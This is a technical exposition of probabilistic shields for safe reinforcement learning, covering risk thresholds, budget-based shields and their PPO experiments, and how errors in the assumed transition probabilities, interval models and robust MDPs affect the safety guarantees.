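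A shield can work in two ways. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace any forbidden action with a permitted one. Neither requires knowing how the learning algorithm works. In most of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, the shield improved learning. They say a shield's main disadvantage is that it needs at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

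If the limit on risk is zero, the shield can use a simple local rule that permits an action only if every possible next state has a minimal risk of 0. An agent that starts in a state with a minimal risk of 0 then always stays in such states. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls a shield maximally permissive if it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. The zero-risk shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

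But many systems can't avoid all risk. In the five-state example, every policy has a risk of at least 0.25, so no action at $s_0$ passes the test. Even when a policy with zero risk exists, the shield blocks every action that could lead to disaster later, no matter how small the probability.

### Filtering actions by their risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the strict rule with a comparison of risks. A conference version followed in 2020. For each action $a$, they compute $\text{val}(a)$, the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Their shield permits $a$ if

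$$\delta \cdot \text{val}(a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} \text{val}(a') .$$

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. With δ = 0.5, it permits actions with at most twice the risk of the safest one. The shield always permits the safest action, so the agent has at least one action available. If progress stalls during training, the designer can temporarily lower δ. This needs no new calculation because the shield already stores all the risks in a table.

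Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the transition probabilities for the ghosts' moves from games in small mazes. They left the dots out of the safety model because dots affect the score but not the danger. For one maze, this reduced the model from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$.

This was still far too large to check as a whole. They used Storm to compute the risk over the next ten steps only, separately for each decision, and combined the results for individual ghosts. The largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core. The average results over 300 training games were:

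| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it rarely led to a win against three ghosts and never against four. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. In a second test with forklifts in a warehouse, a shield for the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

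### How permitted risks add up

This shield limits the risk of each action but not of a whole run, because $\text{val}(a)$ is computed for the safest possible behaviour after $a$, while the agent may take another risk at the next step. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may lead to disaster with high probability.

In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can move on safely or take a shortcut, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next state. In the third state, disaster has a probability of 0.1 whatever the agent does. The minimal risk is therefore 0.1 in every state. Taking one shortcut and then acting safely has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 0.19$. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits both shortcuts, since half of 0.19 is less than the minimal risk of 0.1. An agent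 that takes both has a risk of $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, which exceeds a limit of 0.2 even though either shortcut alone would stay within it.

Longer models make this worse. With twenty optional shortcuts before the last state, each still looks only 1.9 times as risky as moving on, but an agent that takes them all has a risk of 0.89.

Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter version, which permits an action only if the risk under the worst possible behaviour afterwards is within a fixed threshold. They point out that this may be too restrictive and may leave the agent with no permitted action.

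In the example, a shield could permit the second shortcut only if the agent had skipped the first, so it would have to use the history. But even the full history isn't always enough. Suppose the limit on risk is 0.5 and a fair coin sends the agent to state $h$ or state $t$, each of which has one action that is certain to be safe and one that is certain to end in disaster. A policy that takes the dangerous action in either state alone has a risk of 0.5, but a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 1.

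When an agent in $h$ chooses the dangerous action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in $t$. Permitting the action in both states allows a risk of 1, but blocking it in either state interferes with one of the two acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield of this kind is both safe and maximally permissive.

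### Dividing a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the agent to choose, before each step, a risk budget for every possible next state. A state's risk budget is the largest risk that the agent may still take from there. In the coin example, the agent has to decide before the toss whether $h$ or $t$ gets the budget for the dangerous action.

The shield turns the original MDP into a larger one whose states are pairs $(s, q)$, where $q$ is the remaining budget and is at least $\beta(s)$. The agent starts with the overall limit $p$ as its budget. In each step it chooses probabilities $v(a)$ for the available actions and a budget $q'(s')$ for every next state $s'$. The choice must satisfy two conditions:

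$$\sum_a v(a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, q'(s') \;\le\; q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s' .$$

Under the first condition, the average of the next budgets can't exceed the current one. The second stops the agent from entering a state with a budget below that state's $\beta$. An unsafe state has $\beta = 1$, so the agent must reserve a budget of 1 for it.

In the example with two shortcuts, let the limit be 0.2 and let β equal the exact minimal risk, 0.1 in all three states. If the agent takes the first shortcut, the unsafe state gets a budget of 1 and the second state gets $q'$, where

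$$0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9\,q' \le 0.2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q' \le 0.111 .$$

Taking the second shortcut with certainty requires a budget of at least $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 0.19$, so the agent can't do this after taking the first. It can still choose the second shortcut at random, with a probability of at most about 12%. If it skips the first shortcut, it keeps the full budget of 0.2 and can take the second with certainty.

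The budget can also grow when the agent survives a danger. Take the five-state example with a limit of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.26$ at the three undecided states. The fast action leads to $s_3$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.5 each, so it requires a budget of at least $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.26 = 0.63$. At first the agent can't afford it and uses the slow action, which lets it keep 0.5 until it reaches $s_2$. From there it moves to the unsafe state with probability 0.1, to the safe finish with probability 0.3 and back to $s_0$ with probability 0.6. The safe finish needs no budget, so the return to $s_0$ can have $q'$ with

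$$0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot 0 + 0.6\,q' = 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q' = 0.667 .$$

Back at $s_0$, the agent has enough budget for the fast action. If it uses this action once and the slow action from then on, its overall risk is 0.475, which is within the limit. Without a budget, the policy would have to record whether the agent had visited $s_2$.

The inductive property ensures that the agent always has a legal choice. It can take the action with the lowest average of β and give each next state $s'$ a budget of exactly $\beta(s')$. The average is then $B(\beta)(s) \le \beta(s) \le q$. Correctness alone doesn't guarantee a legal choice. With sound value iteration's unchecked bound from the four-state model, an agent in $a$ might have a budget of 0.0475. Its only action leads to $b$ with probability 0.5, and $b$ requires 0.1355, so the agent would need 0.06775. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues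 list interval, sound and optimistic value iteration as sources of an inductive bound, but they don't mention the additional check for sound value iteration.

### Safety and optimality

The safety theorem guarantees that every memoryless policy in the enlarged model reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$. The restriction to memoryless policies is weak because the budget already records the relevant history.

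The proof uses the budget as an upper bound on risk, assigning the state $(s,q)$ the value $q$. The first condition on the agent's choices ensures that the average value after any step is at most $q$, and unsafe states have the value 1. The values therefore form an inductive upper bound for any policy the agent follows, so its risk from $(s,q)$ is at most $q$. Since $q = p$ at the start, the risk from the initial state is at most $p$.

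The theorem holds for every such policy, so even an untrained agent that picks legal actions at random stays within the limit. But the limit applies to each run separately. With a limit of 0.01, an agent that trains for 1,000 runs could still reach an unsafe state in about ten of them.

The second theorem concerns the reward. For any inductive upper bound β, the enlarged model has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic. If β is the exact minimal risk, this policy earns as much discounted reward as any policy of the original MDP that meets the limit, because the shield doesn't exclude any safe policy. A safe policy can set the budget for each next state to its own true risk from that state, and these budgets satisfy both conditions.

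In practice β is slightly above the minimal risk, and the shield may exclude some safe policies. By the theorem, the best reward under the shield approaches the true optimum as β approaches the minimal risk, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below $p$ (Slater's condition). Without this condition, $p$ may equal the minimal risk at the start. In the five-state example with $p = 0.25$, a bound of 0.250001 at $s_0$ exceeds $p$, so the agent can't start.

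The method first computes an inductive upper bound on the minimal risk, then builds the shield, and finally trains the agent inside it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The published pseudocode has "max" in the first step, but the definition and the proofs use the minimum. The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists in the shield, but the learning algorithm may fail to find it.

### Experiments with PPO

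Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed β with interval iteration and trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They used these environments:

| Environment | States in the safety model | Risk limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
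| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pacman | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In the colour bomb and bridge environments, the agent has to move through a grid to a goal without stepping on a bomb or into lava. Each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction in colour bomb and a 4% chance in bridge. In media streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty, and a state is unsafe if the agent has used the faster of two filling rates more than 20 times in 40 steps. The Pacman agent collects coins while avoiding one ghost. As in Jansen and colleagues' work, the safety model leaves out the coins, which keeps it small enough for interval iteration.

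PPO also chooses actions through a neural network of fixed size, while the number of legal mixtures of actions varies with the budget. The implementation therefore lets the agent pick a first and a second choice of action. If the budget covers the first, the agent takes it. If it covers only the second, the agent mixes the two, using the first as often as the budget allows. If it covers neither, the implementation picks a weighted average of the legal mixtures. Two actions are enough because each extreme point of the set of legal mixtures uses at most two.

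For comparison, the researchers trained agents with three other methods: PPO without a shield; PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts an adjustable penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward; and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep each policy update within the limit. Only the shielded agent had a guarantee, and it stayed within the limit in every environment during and after training.

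The shielded agent also earned close to the maximum reward of 1 in the colour bomb and bridge environments. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the safety limit, but neither earned a good reward in all the environments. The researchers suspect that these methods converge slowly when the limit is very strict, so they repeated the comparison with a limit of 0.5. With this limit, CPO reached the best policy in two of the simpler environments, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. Neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian converged within a million steps on the two bridges or the larger colour bomb grid.

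The shield has an advantage in these comparisons because it starts with the exact transition probabilities of the safety model, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO have to learn from experience what is dangerous. The results therefore show how useful a model is when one is available, but they are weaker evidence about which method learns better without one.

The shielded agent took slightly longer to learn than unshielded PPO in most environments and much longer on the bridges. There the fastest way to the goal is straight ahead, and unshielded PPO found it immediately. To stay within a risk limit of 0.01, the shielded agent had to find the bridge or a way around the lava. The budgets also enlarge the set of states and actions it has to explore. Even so, it never needed more than about 100,000 steps to converge.

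### Shields for agents that declare no budget

An agent trained in another way might only propose actions and be unable to divide a budget. Heck and colleagues developed several shields for such agents. Each shield has to assume something about what the agent would do in the parts of the model that the current run hasn't visited.

Their optimistic shield assumes the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else. At each step it calculates how much the chosen action raises the lowest achievable risk, multiplies this by the probability of having reached that point, and adds the result to a running total. Once the total would exceed the limit minus the minimal risk at the start, the shield permits only the safest actions.

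In the example with two shortcuts and a limit of 0.2, the total may rise to $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The first shortcut adds 0.09, so the shield permits it. The second would add $0.9 \cdot 0.09 = 0.081$, so the shield blocks it. But in the coin example, the dangerous action adds $0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.5$ in $h$ and the same in $t$. No run visits both states, so the shield permits the action in each, and the agent's overall risk can reach 1. This shield never blocks a safe policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

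The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. It guarantees that the limit is met, but in the experiments it permitted only the actions that a classical shield permits.

A third design starts with only the safest actions and gradually permits more. After each run, it considers each choice the agent proposed, together with the history that led to it. It adds a choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The resulting shields were guaranteed to be safe and permitted significantly more than the alternatives, but they may need to store a very large number of histories.

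The shield must make these additions between runs. If it made them during a run, it could permit the dangerous action when the agent reached $h$, because it had not yet permitted that action in $t$. In a run that reached $t$ instead, it would permit the action there because it had not yet permitted it in $h$, and the agent's overall risk would again be 1.

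## Why the guarantee depends on known transition probabilities

A shield keeps an agent within its risk limit in the designer's model. Whether the agent stays within that limit in the real system depends on how well the model's transition probabilities match the real ones.

### Where the probabilities enter

Every backup weights the values of the next states by their transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$. All three algorithms use backups to compute their numbers, including the two vectors from which Quatmann and Katoen derive their bounds.

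The graph search for risk-free states and end components checks only whether each transition's probability is exactly zero. Later rounds never revise its results.

The test for an inductive upper bound compares each entry of a vector with a sum computed from the transition probabilities $P$. A shield makes a similar comparison when it checks whether an action keeps the risk within the allowed limit. If $P$ is wrong, a vector can pass the test even though it is below the true risk.

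The distance between the reported number and the real risk therefore has two parts:

$$|\text{reported} - \text{real}| \;\le\; \underbrace{|\text{reported} - \text{risk in the model}|}_{\text{numerical error}} \;+\; \underbrace{|\text{risk in the model} - \text{real}|}_{\text{model error}} .$$

The ε that a user sets limits only the numerical error. A smaller ε, directed rounding and verified code all help control this error, and exact fractions can remove it completely, but none of these affects the model error.

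### A missing transition of 0.0001

In the five-state example, the slow action has a risk of 0.25, which any of the sound methods will confirm to six digits. Suppose that in the real system the slow action also leads from $s_0$ straight to the unsafe state with probability 0.0001, and that the probability of staying in $s_0$ is lower by the same amount. The designer has never seen this transition and has left it out of the model.

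In the model, each visit to $s_0$ leads to disaster before the next visit with probability $0.01 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 0.1 = 0.00001$, and to the safe finish with probability 0.00003. The missing transition adds 0.0001 to the first number. The real risk is therefore

$$\frac{0.00001 + 0.0001}{0.00004 + 0.0001} = \frac{11}{14} \approx 0.79 .$$

This happens to equal the risk of always using the fast action, so being careful now gains the agent nothing, and no policy has a risk below 11/14. A shield with a risk limit of 0.5 would still let the agent start, and its proof would be correct for the model.

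Checking the certificate does not reveal the error either. The vector with 0.3 at $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ passes the upper-bound test in the model. It would fail with the real probabilities, because a backup at $s_0$ gives $0.0001 + 0.9999 \cdot 0.3 = 0.30007$, which is above 0.3. However, the checker does not have the real probabilities.

Even a much rarer transition changes the result. If its probability is $x$, the risk is $(0.00001+x)/(0.00004+x)$:

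| Probability of the missing transition | Real risk at $s_0$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.000001 | 0.27 |
| 0.00001 | 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 |
| 0.001 | 0.97 |

*Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013) uses the term "perturbation function" for a function that describes how a reachability probability responds to small changes in chosen transition probabilities.

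Testing the action would not reliably reveal the problem. If an engineer tries the slow action 10,000 times in $s_0$, the chance of never seeing a transition with probability 0.0001 is about 37%.

### A random walk that is off by 0.01

Even a model that contains every transition can give a badly wrong answer. One example is a random walk on the integers from 0 to 100 that starts at 50. In each step it moves up by one with probability $p$ and down by one otherwise, and it ends at 0, the unsafe state, or at 100. With $p = 0.50$, the risk of reaching 0 is 0.50 by symmetry.

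For other values of $p$, let $h(i)$ be the risk at position $i$. The Bellman equation $h(i) = p\,h(i+1) + (1-p)\,h(i-1)$ rearranges to

$$h(i) - h(i+1) = \rho\,\big(h(i-1) - h(i)\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{1-p}{p} .$$

Each step up lowers the risk by ρ times as much as the step before it. The total drop from 50 to 100 is therefore $\rho^{50}$ times the drop from 0 to 50. The two drops add up to 1, because the risk is 1 at position 0 and 0 at position 100. This gives

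$$h(50) = \frac{\rho^{50}}{1+\rho^{50}} .$$

With $p = 0.49$, $\rho^{50}$ is about 7.39 and the risk is 0.88, but with $p = 0.51$ the risk is 0.12. An engineer who knows only that $p$ is within 0.01 of 0.5 therefore knows only that the risk is between 0.12 and 0.88.

This happens because the runs are long. With $p = 0.49$, the walk drifts down by an average of 0.02 per step, which has little effect over a few steps. But a fair walk takes an average of 2,500 steps to reach an end, and over 2,500 steps the drift adds up to 50, the full distance to the unsafe state.

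### How errors add up over a run

The same effect can be calculated for any model. Fix a policy, so that the agent has no choices left. Let $r$ be its risk according to the model with probabilities $P$, and $r'$ its risk in the real system with probabilities $P'$. Suppose for now that a run the model treats as finished really is finished. At every undecided state $s$, subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

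$$r'(s) - r(s) = e(s) + \sum_{s'} P'(s,s')\,\big(r'(s') - r(s')\big), \qquad e(s) = \sum_{s'} \big(P'(s,s') - P(s,s')\big)\,r(s') .$$

The term $e(s)$ is the error made in a single step from $s$. The remaining sum is the average error at the next state, to which the same equation applies. Substituting repeatedly until the run is finished gives

$$r'(s_0) - r(s_0) = \sum_{s} \big(\text{expected visits to } s \text{ in the real system}\big)\cdot e(s) .$$

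Now suppose that at each state the model puts at most δ of the probability on the wrong next states. All risks lie between 0 and 1, so moving this much probability changes the average by at most δ. Hence

$$|r'(s_0) - r(s_0)| \;\le\; \delta \cdot \big(\text{expected number of steps before the run is decided}\big).$$

In the running example, the missing transition moves 0.0001 of the probability from a state with risk 0.25 to one with risk 1, so $e(s_0) = 0.0001 \cdot 0.75 = 0.000075$. The real system visits $s_0$ about 7,143 times per run. Multiplying $e(s_0)$ by the number of visits gives 0.536, which is exactly the difference between 11/14 and 0.25. The simpler bound with δ gives 0.72. In the random walk, each step moves 0.01 of the probability down by two places, and the model's risk differs by 0.02 over that distance. The error per step is therefore 0.0002, which adds up to the full increase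 of 0.38 over about 1,904 steps.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove the same kind of bound by running two copies of the system side by side, one with the true probabilities and one with the learned ones. They link the random draws so that the copies make different moves with probability at most δ at each step. The two runs can end differently only if they separate before the outcome is decided, and the probability of this is at most δ times the expected number of steps.

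The limit on how much the shield can reduce the reward uses a worst-case number of steps, $N/\eta^N$, where $N$ is the number of states and $\eta$ is the smallest transition probability. Counting only the five states of the running example, this is 50 billion steps, while the model's actual average is 25,252.5. The safety proof does not rely on this bound.

### Why slow models are the most sensitive

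The derivation also works with the two systems swapped, so the designer can use the average run length in the model, which a model checker can compute. For the slow action, keeping the model error below 0.01 requires δ to be at most 0.0000004. For the fast action, runs take about 2.1 steps, and a δ of 0.0001 can change the risk by only about 0.0002. The designer therefore knows the risk of the reckless policy quite precisely but can't trust the figure for the careful policy.

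Long runs magnify numerical errors too. *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains* (2024) describes how an error in the probability of reaching a state is multiplied by the expected number of visits once the process gets there, which is 25,000 for $s_0$ in the running example. A tool can reduce a numerical error by running longer or using more digits, but reducing the model error requires better information about the real system.

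Risk over a limited number of steps is easier to estimate reliably, because the risk within $k$ steps changes by at most $k\delta$, however long the full run lasts. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the error over 100 steps is at most 0.01. However, this estimate leaves out everything that happens after those steps.

A small error can have a large effect only if runs are long. Even then, it changes the risk only if it moves probability between states with different risks. In the running example, all three undecided states have a risk of 0.25. If the real probability of moving from $s_0$ to $s_1$ is 0.0101 instead of 0.01, runs get slightly shorter, but the risk stays at exactly 0.25.

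### Why a missing transition can be worse than a misjudged one

In the running example, an error of 0.0001 in the existing transitions of the slow action can raise the risk to at most 0.25025, which happens when 0.0001 is moved from the safe finish to the unsafe state at $s_2$. An error of the same size that adds a transition missing from the model raises the risk to 0.79.

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, explains the difference by measuring errors as ratios. Suppose that two models have the same transition graph, and that each probability in one is within a factor of $1+c$ of the corresponding probability in the other. For a model with $n$ states, the optimal values then differ by at most

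$$(1+c)^{2n} - 1 .$$

An error of 0.0001 changes a probability of 0.01 by a factor of about 1.01. With five states, Chatterjee's bound is then about 0.1, which is far above the actual change but still useful. The bound based on run length is 2.5, which rules out nothing. Chatterjee's bound doesn't apply to a missing transition, because the ratio between 0.0001 and 0 is infinite.

Chatterjee also states the result with $c$ replaced by the largest absolute error divided by the smallest non-zero probability in one model. For that version to hold, the smallest probability must be taken over both models. For example, if a probability of 0.01 in one model is 0.005 in the other, the absolute error is 0.005. Dividing it by 0.01 gives one half, but the two probabilities differ by a factor of two.

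With a known graph, the policy itself is also robust. Chatterjee proves that if the errors are small enough, a memoryless policy that is optimal in one model is nearly optimal in the other. In the running example, the policy's risk is guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the real minimum if no probability is off by more than about 0.0000025. The allowed error shrinks as the number of states grows. Chatterjee uses a chain with two absorbing ends, like the random walk, to show that the effect of a small error really can grow in proportion to the number of states.

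No such guarantee is possible without a known graph. Chatterjee's counterexample uses two models of a process. In the first model, the process stays in its initial state forever. In the second, it moves to another state with probability ε > 0 at each step. The probability of eventually reaching that other state is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, however small ε is.

For a safety problem, the five-state example has the same weakness at the safe finish $s_4$. The graph search gives $s_4$ a risk of 0 because the process never leaves it in the model. If the real system can fail there with probability one in a billion per step and runs forever, disaster is certain from every state. The bound based on run length still holds, but only if it uses the real system's run length, because reaching $s_4$ no longer settles the outcome.

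A missing transition can also make the tool choose the wrong policy. For the robot in rooms A and B, the safest policy in the model is to keep walking. If each walk carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fall that the model omits, this policy has a risk of 1. Taking the stairs, which has a much higher risk than walking in the model, is then the best choice, with a risk of about 0.5.

Proofs in this area therefore often assume that the graph is correct. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses such an assumption, called constant support, to show that small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the values.

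### How strong the requirement is

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that knowing the safety dynamics is a strong assumption, though most shielding methods make it. They suggest relaxing it later by repeatedly learning a better conservative estimate and updating the shield. The 2026 paper on robust shielding says the requirement is "seldom met in practice". Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the requirement to model checking, which needs a fully specified MDP. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, note that engineers rarely know quantities such as failure rates and the probability of losing a data packet precisely.

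Most of these papers introduce methods that need less knowledge, so stressing the problem helps their case. But the 2025 paper acknowledges the same limitation in its own method, and the two examples above show that knowing the probabilities approximately can be far from enough. There are several replies to the objection, some stronger than others.

### Modelling only what affects safety

A designer can use a smaller model, called a safety abstraction, that merges states whose differences don't affect safety. Merged states must allow the same actions, carry the same labels and lead to each group of states with the same probabilities. The Pacman model without coins is an example.

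The approach works best when the safety rule depends only on the agent's own behaviour. For example, the media streaming rule only limits how often the agent uses the fast filling rate. The agent can count these uses without knowing how quickly data leave the buffer, so unknown probabilities are not a problem for this rule.

In Pacman, the designer has to know the probabilities of the ghost's movements as precisely with an abstraction as without one. An abstraction can also introduce model error by merging states that have different transition probabilities. If the ghost tends to go where most coins are left, this happens when the abstraction merges two states with the same positions but different coins.

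Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that when the abstraction is valid, a shield computed on it also keeps the agent safe in the full system. The shield might still exclude some safe policies. Their result on rewards assumes that the history of abstract states determines the full state. This is true of Pacman, where the agent's path determines which coins are left. Without this assumption, a policy could be safe because it uses information that the abstraction ignores, and the shield would exclude it.

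Safety abstractions are therefore worth using wherever they apply. They reduce the number of probabilities that must be known, but each of those must still be known just as accurately.

### Systems with specified dynamics

For some systems, the probabilities are part of the design. The rules of a dice game or the code of a simulator fix them exactly. In a randomised protocol, the designers choose the probability that a device waits before it tries again. If the question is about the rules, code or protocol as written, the model's transition probabilities have no error.

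Engineered systems usually combine specified and measured probabilities. The protocol's random choices are known, but the rate at which the network loses messages depends on where it is installed. The bridge experiment from 2025, with its risk limit of 0.01 and episodes of up to 600 steps, shows how accurate the measured probabilities may need to be. For a real robot, the bound based on run length would guarantee a risk below 0.02, twice the limit, only if the model's error per step were below 0.000017. A designer could not expect to know a slipping rate of 0.04 that precisely. The bound is pessimistic, so the actual error in the risk may be much smaller, but proving this would take a closer analysis of the model.

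A more modest claim is that the transition graph is known even if the probabilities are not. Brorholt and colleagues consider this much more realistic than assuming the exact probabilities are known, and *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) calls the graph "often known". According to Chatterjee, this is because a system's state consists of variables, and engineers typically know which ones a given step can change.

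This is convincing for software and digital hardware, where a step can change only what the program allows, but less so for a robot in a building, where the missing transitions are events that nobody thought of. Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible because, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, a transition that never occurs in a large sample may still be possible. A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. In the running example, assuming a minimum of 0.01 would wrongly rule out the transition with probability 0.0001.

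### A set that contains the true probabilities

A guarantee doesn't require the exact probabilities. The designer can supply a set of possible transition distributions for each state and action, as in a robust MDP, and the tool computes the risk under the worst distribution in each set. If the real distributions are in the sets, the real risk can't be higher than the computed bound. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a shield built this way keeps the agent within the risk limit in the real system.

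Engineers can sometimes supply such sets when they don't know the exact probabilities. For example, a manufacturer may be able to promise that a part fails at most once in 10,000 uses without knowing the actual rate. The sets must still allow for every transition that could occur. An interval from 0 to 0.0001 covers the missing transition in the running example, but the original problem returns if the set excludes that transition.

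Long runs also make this kind of guarantee more likely to rule out safe policies. With the interval from 0 to 0.0001, the risk of the slow action is 0.25 in the best case and 11/14 in the worst, so the tool correctly does not certify a limit of 0.3. If the transition doesn't exist, the designer loses a safe policy, but the available information could not have shown that it was safe.

Separate intervals can give needlessly pessimistic risk bounds when several transitions depend on the same unknown quantity. Suppose a system fails if exactly one of two messages gets lost, and the loss rate $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If both messages have the same loss rate, the risk is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. A tool that treats the two rates as independent allows 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, so it reports a worst-case risk of 0.68.

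Parametric MDPs avoid this because their probabilities are formulas in shared parameters, and Mallik and Žikelić prove properties for every parameter value in a given region. But their definition allows the policy to depend on the parameters. For example, an unknown parameter might determine which of two doors leads to danger. Each value has a safe policy, but an agent that doesn't know the value can't tell which policy to use. Certifying this agent requires a single policy that is safe for all the values, as in a robust MDP.

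The guarantee is then only as reliable as the claim that the sets contain the true probabilities. A physical limit or a specification may establish this claim with certainty. If the sets are estimated from data, they contain the true probabilities only at some confidence level, and the bound on the risk holds at the same level.

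## Bounds under estimated transition probabilities, 2014 to 2026

When transition probabilities are estimated from data, a designer works with two kinds of interval. Interval iteration bounds the risk of each state with an interval that more computation can narrow. An interval around a transition probability expresses what the designer doesn't know about the real system, and only more data or better knowledge can narrow it.

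### Interval MDPs and robust MDPs

An interval MDP gives a lower limit $L(s,a,s')$ and an upper limit $U(s,a,s')$ for each transition probability. The possible distributions for action $a$ in state $s$ are those that respect all the limits and sum to 1:

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \Big\{ \mu \;:\; L(s,a,s') \le \mu(s') \le U(s,a,s') \text{ for every } s', \;\; \sum_{s'} \mu(s') = 1 \Big\}.$$

A robust MDP is more general, because $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ can be any set of distributions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as a game in which the agent picks the actions and an adversary picks the distributions. The robust Bellman operator for minimal risk keeps unsafe states at 1 and gives every other state the value

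$$B_{\text{rob}}(x)(s) = \min_{a} \; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, x(s') .$$

The adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Grand-Clément calls this assumption sa-rectangularity and shows that it lets the usual fixed-point algorithms work. The assumption also makes these models too pessimistic when several transitions depend on one unknown quantity.

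### The worst-case backup

For an interval MDP, a tool can find the worst distribution for an action without trying them all:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current risk values.
2. Give each next state its lower limit.
3. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the riskiest state. Fill each state up to its upper limit before moving to the next.

Take $s_2$ in the five-state example, with a current value of 0.3 at $s_0$. Suppose the designer knows the three probabilities only to within these limits:

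| Next state | Risk value | Limits | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_3$ (unsafe) | 1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| $s_0$ | 0.3 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.60 |
| $s_4$ (safe finish) | 0 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.25 |

The lower limits add up to 0.80, which leaves 0.20 to assign. The unsafe state gets 0.10, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.15, and the other 0.10 goes to $s_0$. The new value at $s_2$ is $0.15 \cdot 1 + 0.60 \cdot 0.3 = 0.33$. The vector with 0.3 at all three undecided states was an inductive upper bound under the exact probabilities, which gave 0.28 at $s_2$, but it no longer is because 0.33 is above 0.3.

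If the same limits apply on every visit and the other probabilities are exact, the worst-case risk of the slow action solves $r = 0.15 + 0.60\,r$, which gives 0.375. Starting with the safest state instead gives the best case, $r = 0.05 + 0.60\,r$, which gives 0.125. With these limits around 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the risk can be anywhere from half to one and a half times the original 0.25.

The worst distribution is always an extreme one, in which all probabilities but at most one are at a lower or upper limit. There can be exponentially many of these, and Haddad and Monmege give an example with three next states and five of them. Sorting avoids checking every extreme distribution and takes on the order of $N \log N$ operations for $N$ next states.

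### Stopping soundly on an interval model

Haddad and Monmege extended interval iteration to interval MDPs, but they let the policy choose the distribution as well as the action. Their maximum is therefore the risk of the most dangerous policy under the most dangerous probabilities, and a user needs this value to show that every policy is safe. Their minimum is the risk of the safest policy under the most favourable probabilities, so if it exceeds the limit, no policy can meet the limit. A designer usually wants a value between these two, because the agent minimises the risk but the probabilities may be unfavourable. If the designer has fixed a memoryless policy, only the probabilities can vary, and the maximum is the worst-case risk of that policy.

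The difficult part of Haddad and Monmege's extension was preparing the model. A transition whose probability lies between 0 and 0.5 may or may not exist, so the transition graph depends on the chosen distribution. One could list every extreme distribution as a separate action and use the algorithm for ordinary MDPs, but the list can be exponentially long. They proved that one can find the end components in polynomial time without listing the distributions, and that merging the zero-risk ones directly in the interval model gives the same result as using the list. For maximal probabilities, they found an exact compact version of the merge hard to compute, so they used an approximate one that still makes the two vectors converge to the same values.

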